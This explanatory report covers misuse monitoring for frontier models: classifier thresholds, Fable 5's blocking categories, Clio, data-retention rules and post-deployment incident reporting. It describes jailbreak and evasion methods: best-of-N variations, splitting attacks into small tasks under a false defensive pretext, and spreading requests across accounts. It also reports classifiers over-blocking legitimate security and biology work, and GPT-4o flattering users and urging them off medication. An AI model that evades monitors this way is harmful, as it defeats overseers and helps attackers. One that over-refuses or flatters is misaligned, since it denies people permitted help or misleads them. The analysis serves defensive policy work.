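Lowering the threshold catches more harm but blocks more legitimate work. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs c and a missed harmful one costs C. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p)c on average, and letting it through costs pC. The developer should block it when

p > c / (c + C)

If missing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. For a request that might help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio could be a million to one, and almost any suspicion would justify a block. Nobody can measure these harms well, but the difference in their size is why a cautious developer blocks requests that it believes are probably harmless.

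Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to retrain the classifier so its scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly.

### A thousand harmful requests in 100 million

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues measured. It produces

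- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alarms, and
- 99,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 500,000 false alarms.

Only about one in 527 of the classifier's alarms is real. The classifier is rarely wrong about any single request, but only one request in 100,000 is harmful, so false alarms far outnumber real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

At five minutes per alarm, the developer would need about 5,200 human reviewers working eight-hour days. It can instead add a second stage of automatic review, such as a slower, more capable model that processes the whole conversation. Suppose this stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

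| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 950 | 500,000 | 0.2% | 5,200 |
| After the second stage | 855 | 5,000 | 15% | 61 |

Sixty-one reviewers is a realistic number for a large company, but the second stage also discards 95 true alarms, so 145 of the 1,000 harmful requests now go undetected.

The improvement depends on the second stage making different mistakes from the first. If both models flag messages for the same alarming words, the second might pass on 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%. Reviewers would then receive about 50,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be real.

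Anthropic has built a system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The paper reports that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 50,000 requests in the example above.

How confident the developer needs to be depends on what it does next. A 1 in 527 chance of harm justifies sending a request to a weaker model if missing a harmful request is more than about 530 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That chance is far too low to justify closing someone's account or reporting them to the police. Even after the second stage, about six out of seven people accused because of a single alarm would be innocent.

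### Fable 5's safety margin

In July 2026, Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model, after its suspension. At the same time, it showed how it had set its thresholds by publishing the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sending stolen data out of a network, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
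| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing attack programs, finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing captured malware, security training | Allow everything |

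Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, for example to check whether an intruder could evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these techniques because it thinks attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Blocking the high-risk category is harder to justify because it covers the daily work of professional testers, who have to apply for trusted access.

The rule about finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find the ones they would catch, because defenders can then fix them. The range of flaws Fable 5 is allowed to find should therefore grow as other models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, has matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests, which gives Anthropic a good reason to reconsider what it blocks.

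Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that it expects to be harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls these requests the safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, when the classifier slightly misjudges a request and lets it through, the request is usually harmless. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifier still reaches only harmless material. A universal jailbreak would get past the whole margin, and Anthropic thinks that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

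A false positive does less harm if the service falls back to an older model than if it refuses, since the user usually still gets some help. However, the service also notifies the user of each fallback, so an attacker can try different wordings to learn which ones trigger it.

#### Complaints from security professionals

Security professionals started complaining within a day of Fable's launch. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who said the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said that just asking for secure code got him the weaker model, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026). Suiche still thought it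 was better to launch with strict limits and loosen them later than to let dangerous requests through by accident.

Three weeks later the limits became stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the government order that took the model offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

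Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and started Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, objected that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models without such limits.

Anthropic's own tests support her on this technique. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. When the new classifier blocked one of these requests, it sent the user to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which could do the same thing. The block could still have some value if attackers might have developed the technique into something more powerful, but Anthropic found no sign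 that the technique exposed abilities unique to Mythos.

Neither the complaints nor Anthropic's low average across all sessions shows how common false positives are for defenders in general. People who have had no trouble seldom post about it, and the average isn't specific to defenders.

### Cutting biology fallbacks by 85%

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because its tests suggested the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmless work can look very similar to weapons development, since scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

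On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

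Some fallbacks are intended, so an 85% cut in fallbacks is not necessarily an 85% cut in false positives. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, 100 of them for dual-use work that Anthropic meant to block, and the new one causes 150. If the new classifier still catches all 100 dual-use requests, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50, a cut of 94%. If it catches only 60, false positives have fallen to 90, but 40 risky requests a day now get through.

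Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a catch rate. Without that rate, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold. More accurate classification is the more likely explanation, because Anthropic describes using new rules and new training.

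The update helped patients, students and doctors much more than biologists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Since these fields are dual use, a better classifier may not help much, and researchers in them need trusted access instead.

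### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A classifier that checks each request separately gives an attacker many chances. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of the same request, hoping that one gets through. If the classifier misses 5% of the variations at random, 14 attempts give the attacker about an even chance of success, and 100 attempts give a 99.4% chance. But repeated attempts can also set off dozens of alarms, so a developer that counts alarms per account can close the account early.

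Misuse is harder to detect when no single step triggers an alert. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group split the attacks into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security company doing defensive tests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent operation that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, handed parts of that attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

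Connecting a user's requests can turn weak clues into strong evidence. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only 2 in 100,000. If the clues are independent, ten requests raise it to about 1%, and 20 raise it to about 91%. But if the attacker sends one request from each of 20 accounts that the developer can't connect, the chance for each account stays at 2 in 100,000.

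A professional tester would leave many of the same clues as someone misusing the service, so a high misuse score is a reason to find out who the user is before taking drastic action.

To connect requests to one another, the developer has to store some record of them. Even under a zero data retention contract, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often an account is flagged. But if every step of a harmful project passes the classifiers, the useful evidence is in the requests themselves, which the provider has already discarded under such a contract. In the previous year's espionage campaign, for example, a single request to test a password would have looked like ordinary security work, but the sequence of requests showed what the operators were doing.

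### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

If a developer does store conversations, its staff could read them, but they would invade users' privacy and get through only a tiny fraction. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns with much less human reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other personal details.
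2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
4. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "software development" and work down to a specific kind of task.

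Researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had missed some requests for Claude to translate harmful material. They had also wrongly flagged people who were improving their own CVs, probably because of the personal information in them, and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. In another case, Clio revealed a group of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

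Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. Because it discards small groups, it will probably miss one careful person planning one attack. It is better at finding misuse by many accounts, or a type of misuse that nobody has thought to look for. The developer still needs classifiers for rare and serious requests. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, a small number of authorised staff can also trace a group back to individual accounts, so users have less privacy than the published summaries might suggest.

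In *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic credited Clio and a related method, hierarchical summarisation, with helping it detect misuse. Hierarchical summarisation uses a model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, which can reveal that thousands of innocent-looking clicks belong to one advertising fraud. The report describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Its operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on real people's posts.

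Later that year, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to set ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. OpenAI has published similar reports, including the one about fake law firms.

These reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what share it catches, because a developer has no direct way to count the operations it missed.

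### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Anthropic decided that the risk from its Mythos-class models justified storing more data. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began keeping all requests to these models and their answers for 30 days, even for businesses with zero data retention contracts. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models. It changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

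Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the original terms. Only a small group of approved employees could see a conversation, and only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Their software prevented them from copying or downloading the text, and a log they could not alter recorded each viewing. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

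The current terms, in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, are slightly looser. Anthropic can now keep a conversation for longer if its automatic systems have flagged it, even without an investigation. Given the base-rate problem, most flagged conversations are likely to be harmless. A customer worried about confidentiality should ask how many conversations Anthropic flags and how long it keeps them.

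Many regulated businesses could not accept the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that laws and professional duties strictly limit who may see material such as lawyers' privileged documents, unpublished financial information and reports on drug safety. Letting another company store such data would also have forced many of these businesses to notify their own customers and change their contracts. They mostly understood why monitoring needed stored data, but they objected to Anthropic holding it and to Anthropic's employees being able to read it.

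The rule also gave Anthropic's main competitor an opportunity. On August 19, OpenAI said it could monitor its most advanced models without keeping business customers' data, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced a system that would let customers store the data themselves.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pressure from business customers. The retreat was only partial, because the 30-day rule still applies to organisations with zero data retention contracts unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for an exception.

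Anthropic also accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring by giving eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. For the earliest customers, this lasted about 12 weeks. During that time, Anthropic could not look for patterns across these customers' stored conversations, although it had said in June that some attacks can be detected only that way. The risk of deliberate misuse was probably low because the customers were mostly large, well-known businesses, but their API keys could be stolen as easily as other customers' keys.

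### Letting customers keep the records

With Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its requests and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity suggesting that someone has stolen the customer's password. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that describes the problem without including any requests or answers. Pogorelec explains that the customer's security team can then look up the underlying conversations in its own records.

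OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as software that looks for patterns across related conversations on storage the customer controls. The customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity. Even when the software flags a conversation, OpenAI's staff cannot read it unless the customer shares it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps and has people review.

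OpenAI reserves the right to end zero data retention for a particular customer and model after written notice. It can then store encrypted conversations, which its staff may read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can switch the customer to what it calls Safety Retention, which lets it store flagged conversations and have people read them.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Which people may read them | Who gets the alerts |
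|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers, usually after an automatic flag | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI gets type and severity |
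| OpenAI's private retention | On OpenAI's computers, encrypted | OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | The customer in full; OpenAI gets type and severity |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers, for flagged conversations | OpenAI |

The entry for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards applies to customers who have chosen every option. Anthropic lets customers turn on their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automatic review separately, so a company that chooses only the storage may still be subject to human review. A group representing large banks said its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", which suggests that even the strictest arrangement may allow human review in some cases.

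#### Are the new systems in use?

Both systems are available, but only to selected organisations. Anthropic has deployed its system to its first customers, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec reported on November 25 that it was in public beta (a trial version open to customers) through Anthropic's own service, Amazon and Google, but did not yet support Microsoft Foundry. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data on its own systems.

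OpenAI started testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August and planned a wider release in September. By late November, its documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers, with a set-up guide and a technical paper. Neither company has given figures in these documents for how much misuse its system catches, so it is too early to judge whether the new monitoring works as well as the old.

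#### What moving the records does not solve

Some critics reject the term "zero data retention" for an arrangement that requires a stored copy. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, rightly argues that where a copy is kept and whether it exists are separate questions. The distinction matters because a hacker who breaks into the customer's cloud account could find weeks of conversations that would not exist under the older contracts. The added risk is probably small for a bank that already guards far more sensitive records in the same account.

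Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's staff now also have to deal with the alerts. Large banks already have teams that do this for other security systems, but a small medical practice may have nobody to do it. If nobody reads the practice's alerts, nobody will stop the misuse that the software detects.

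Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the main difficulty is verification. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says the design is feasible because security companies have worked from indirect signals for a generation. But a provider that sees only an alert has to trust the customer's account of what happened, and the customer has to trust that the provider's software takes nothing from its records except the alert.

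Sending the alert to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a company's API key, or an AI agent has started breaking into the company's databases, its security team can act quickly. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, the alert warns the offender. OpenAI still learns the type and severity of the activity and can use them to decide whether to close the account. Anthropic has not explained in its announcement what it learns when its software flags a customer.

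Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who is eligible, but an honest customer may have dishonest users. The military institutes' scientists, for example, reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. In such a case, the partner would have to recognise the problem from an alert and decide to act against its own paying users.

Misuse spread over several companies is harder still to detect. A group like the one working for Alibaba, which used thousands of false accounts, could send parts of a project through several customers. Each customer would hold a few harmless-looking pieces under its own encryption keys. To find the project, the monitoring software would have to compare records from different customers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its announcement whether its software can do that.

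## Finding out what happens in other companies' products and in the world

A developer that checks every request can catch someone asking for malware, because the request itself is evidence. It is much less likely to catch harm that begins with an ordinary question and a plausible answer. The question may come through another company's product, and the injury may happen offline weeks later.

### One wrong answer and five partial records

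Suppose a woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She asks her clinic's app whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the app answers yes, at the usual dose. That is reasonable advice for most adults, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The clinic's records list her warfarin, but the app did not send that information to the model. Three weeks later she goes to a hospital in another town with a bleeding stomach. The doctors treat her, and nobody asks where she got the idea of taking ibuprofen.

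A software company built the app and buys access to the model through a cloud provider.

| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and the request and answer if its contracts let it see them | That the patient takes warfarin, and what she did next |
| Cloud provider | Whose account sent the request, when, and to which model | Who the patient is, and whether the answer was right for her |
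| App builder | The app's instructions, the records it sends and the whole conversation | What happened to the patient, and perhaps what the developer has changed |
| Clinic | Her medicines, her history and any letter from the hospital | What the app sent to the model, and what it answered |
| Patient | What she read, what she took and how she felt | That the answer was wrong, and which companies produced it |

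This exchange contains nothing for a safety classifier to flag, since the question and answer are dangerous only given the missing fact. The hospital has the diagnosis but does not know about the app.

Monitoring in healthcare is usually split as well. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes product developers checking whether a system's performance drifts, while the organisations that adopt it check the safety of patients and clinical work. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, warn that separate data stores may limit this monitoring and that complaints and serious accidents alone are unlikely to be enough. In the warfarin case, the app's performance has not changed, so a check for drift finds nothing.

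Hospital statistics would not reveal the problem either. Suppose 100,000 patients at 200 clinics use the app in a month, and 1,000 of them would have gone to hospital anyway. The app gives the wrong answer to 200 people on warfarin, and 10 of them go to hospital because of it. Total admissions rise to 1,010, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 30 a month, so nobody would notice the increase. But the 200 people who got the wrong answer would have about 12 admissions, compared with two at the average rate. To find that pattern, someone would have to match the app builder's list of people who got the answer with the hospitals' lists of admissions.

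### Three kinds of information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should help join such records. It divides the information into three kinds.

| Information | Examples | Who usually holds it | Why others do not get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How companies integrate models | Which apps use a model, in which industries and how heavily | The cloud provider or developer that hosts the model | Customers expect confidentiality, and the figures could show rivals where to find business |
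| How people use applications | What patients ask, and which records and tools the app uses | The app builder, and partly the host | Conversations are private, and patterns of use are commercially valuable |
| What impacts and incidents follow | Injuries, near misses and changes in how people seek care | Hospitals, regulators and the people affected, if anyone has collected it | Medical records are private, and collecting the data costs money that nobody may have agreed to pay |

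Open-weight models make even the first kind hard to collect. If thousands of clinics run a downloaded model on their own computers, each clinic is its own host, and nobody has a list of them.

A government can collect totals of model use by industry without reading anyone's conversations. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. With similar powers over model hosts, a regulator could learn, for example, that half the country's clinics depended on one model, and would know whom to warn if that model had a fault.

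Conversations are harder to share safely. Stein and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their conversations or removing personal details before analysis. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data.

Information about impacts is probably the hardest to get, because someone often has to create it by following up patients or surveying the public. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring can be poor when the industry pays for it, and that promising companies full confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety.

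### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they told the public. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test. Seven companies submitted their own reports, half as many as in 2024, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents.

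The average was lower still for usage data and impact, and slightly higher for monitoring after release.

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
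| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

No company published detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader on usage data because it published findings from a million conversations, but these were consumer conversations, which would not include those of patients using a clinic's app.

A developer could also earn a point by stating that it lacked some information and naming the company that had it. IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to other businesses, said they lacked key information from deployers about how much their models were used and for what. Their high scores may therefore partly reflect their openness about what they did not know.

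The monitoring scores have a different limitation. Companies earned those points by publishing things like a reward scheme for finding flaws, a procedure for reporting misuse and a way to send feedback. These help people who already know that something has gone wrong, so a developer could have all of them and still never hear about the woman on warfarin.

### Unannounced updates

A company that tested its app's medical advice in March may be using a different AI system by June without knowing it. The model provider can change the weights, the filters, its standing instructions or the way it assigns requests to models without changing the name customers use. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) investigated in *Silent Updates* whether outsiders could find out about such changes.

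Abraham and Bucknall's August study covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API. They scored each company on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, about version names, change notices, retirement of old models and safety tests. They relied on public documents, contract terms and ordinary API responses, and searched archived web pages for earlier versions. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score but did not score the companies independently.

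The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to select an exact version | 5 |
| Describes changes in how existing models behave | 3 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 |
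| Lets an outsider confirm that the model answering is the one it tested | 0 |

The one company that named the exact version was Anthropic, and it did so only for some of its results. (Abraham and Bucknall's text once gives four companies, not three, for describing changes in behaviour, but their scores show three.)

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months, so an app that used it could get a new model with each release. DeepSeek recorded these releases publicly, and a customer who read its notes could have kept up.

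The same model can also behave differently depending on who sells it. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven hosting services. Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI does not apply on its own API. Some hosts store a model's weights with less numerical precision, which saves computing power but can change the answers. Of the seven, only Together AI said what precision it used. None of the developers with both a chatbot and an API said exactly which version of the model ran the chatbot. A doctor who tries the public chatbot may therefore learn little about how the clinic's app will answer.

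The study measured what companies disclosed, so it cannot show how often they make unannounced changes or whether those changes cause harm. It is good evidence that customers and regulators would have trouble finding out. Outside testing can only partly substitute for disclosure, because six of the nine companies have contract terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover such testing.

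Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, another host, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can return to the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to filters, instructions and similar parts. Companies would also have to update their documents when answers to a fixed set of questions shift, and repeat the safety tests when abilities or refusals change a lot. The log would help even if companies tuned their models to keep answers to the fixed questions steady while other answers changed.

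Until such rules exist, an app builder can select an exact model version where the provider allows it and save the version's name with every answer. It should also rerun its own medical questions regularly, because the filters around the model may change even if the version doesn't.

### Reports from the people affected

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that it was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that users notice failures that a developer's tests have missed.

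Social media worked well in that case because the fault seemed to affect everyone and produced answers funny or alarming enough to share. Bad advice about ibuprofen affects few people and looks dull. Dai and colleagues therefore propose permanent reporting schemes, each tied to a particular AI system. People report bad experiences, an administrator combines the reports, and a pattern of similar reports leads to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital group, or an outside body. The researchers know of no such public scheme for AI in mainstream use.

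Combining reports makes a large difference when harm is rare. In the example above, the app injures 10 patients a month across 200 clinics, so each clinic has one injured patient every 20 months on average. If one in ten injured patients files a report, a single clinic will get a report about once every 17 years, while a shared scheme will get 12 a year.

The closest existing example is the American system for reporting problems after vaccination. Officials compare how often people report a condition after a particular vaccine with how often it normally occurs. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, stood out in this way after COVID-19 vaccination. An unusually high number of reports gives researchers a reason to investigate, though a single report does not show that the vaccine caused the illness.

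The same method could work for an AI product if someone knew how much people had used it. Twelve reports would be a rate of one in 100,000 if the product had given 1.2 million answers, but one in 1,000 if it had given 12,000. Developers seldom publish these usage figures. Dai and colleagues describe this difficulty in an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Without usage data, nobody could tell from the posts how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the growth.

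Problems with AI are also harder to report than problems with vaccines, for two reasons. A model can change from week to week under the same name, which a vaccine's recipe normally does not. People also know when they have had an injection, but a patient may not know that a generative model wrote the advice they received, or that the advice was wrong. Hospitals could catch some of these cases by asking patients with drug reactions whether they had used an app or chatbot for advice.

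People's reports matter even for faults inside a service, where automatic monitoring should work best. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors detected the rest. Monitors probably miss a larger share of injuries that happen outside the service.

### Incident databases and near misses

Several public databases collect cases of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds cases by scanning the news. Both depend on somebody recognising that AI played a part and saying so publicly, and a single patient's stomach bleed would rarely make the news.

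The databases also count different things. Suppose a pharmacist had noticed the warfarin and stopped the woman from buying ibuprofen. The case would qualify for the AI Incident Database, which includes near harm, but not under the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. There is also no agreement on whether the same bad answer given to 200 patients is one incident or 200.

Many entries contain little information about how a model behaves. Dai and colleagues mention one about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. It documents what the police did but would not help anyone estimate how often the software makes mistakes. A rise in entries may also mean only that journalists are paying more attention. App builders can use the databases to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but not to measure how often it happens.

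Aviation crews report dangerous events even when nobody gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses with AI. Such reporting would work well in medicine, because the pharmacist who stops the sale can discover the same fault that a hospital would otherwise discover after an injury. But unlike a pilot, who knows which aircraft was involved, the pharmacist can't tell which AI product the customer used. The report would therefore have to reach the app builder, who could look up the conversation.

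Someone must then act on the reports, and an AI reporting scheme with no staff to investigate them would probably achieve little. Stein and colleagues note that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

### Marks that trace an output to its source

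A developer can also put a hidden mark, or watermark, in its model's output so that people who find the output later can tell where it came from. In one method for text, software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words in half and makes the model favour one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words in a passage. An unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 of them and would reach 140 less than once in 100 million tries, so a passage with 140 is very unlikely to be unmarked.

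Short answers are much harder to trace. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen at the usual dose" has only nine words. Even in a ten-word answer, seven words from the favoured half would be very weak evidence of a watermark, since unmarked text has at least that many 17% of the time. Rewording a longer answer can also weaken the watermark, and a doctor who repeats the advice aloud removes it.

The EU's AI Act has required some marking of AI-generated content since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on marking by the end of July. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that signing the code is voluntary and is not conclusive proof of compliance. A mark can satisfy the basic duty by showing that content is artificial, without identifying the model that produced it.

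Watermarks are most useful for content that turns up with no known source, such as a fake video of a politician. They would add little in the clinic's case, because the patient already knows the advice came from the app. Investigators need to know which version of the model answered, what instructions it had and whether it received the list of medicines. A reference number on each answer, which the app builder could match to its stored records, would help them more than a watermark.

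### Monitoring duties in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than disclosure. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release and using what they learn, including from serious incidents and near misses, to reassess the risks. They also accept that they must keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time they hear of an incident the relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", as in the warfarin case.

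The chapter applies only to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect society as a whole. It does not cover products built on those models. Signatories acknowledge that it is important to cooperate with the companies that build these products, but the code cannot require an app builder that has not signed it to send the developer anything.

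Its priorities are also far from ordinary medical mistakes. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The same wrong advice spread through thousands of apps might qualify, but a developer would first have to discover that the cases were connected.

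The AI Act sets separate monitoring duties for providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, so the app builder will have its own duties if the clinic's app falls into that class. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that there are no validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment and no agreement on how to compare incident data over time. A company could therefore meet its obligations under either set of rules in good faith and still miss the problem.

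Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers in the EU whether or not they sign. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had signed it in full, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed any part. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include ordering recalls, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers let the Commission question a developer about a known problem, but the developer may know no more about the injured patient than the Commission does.

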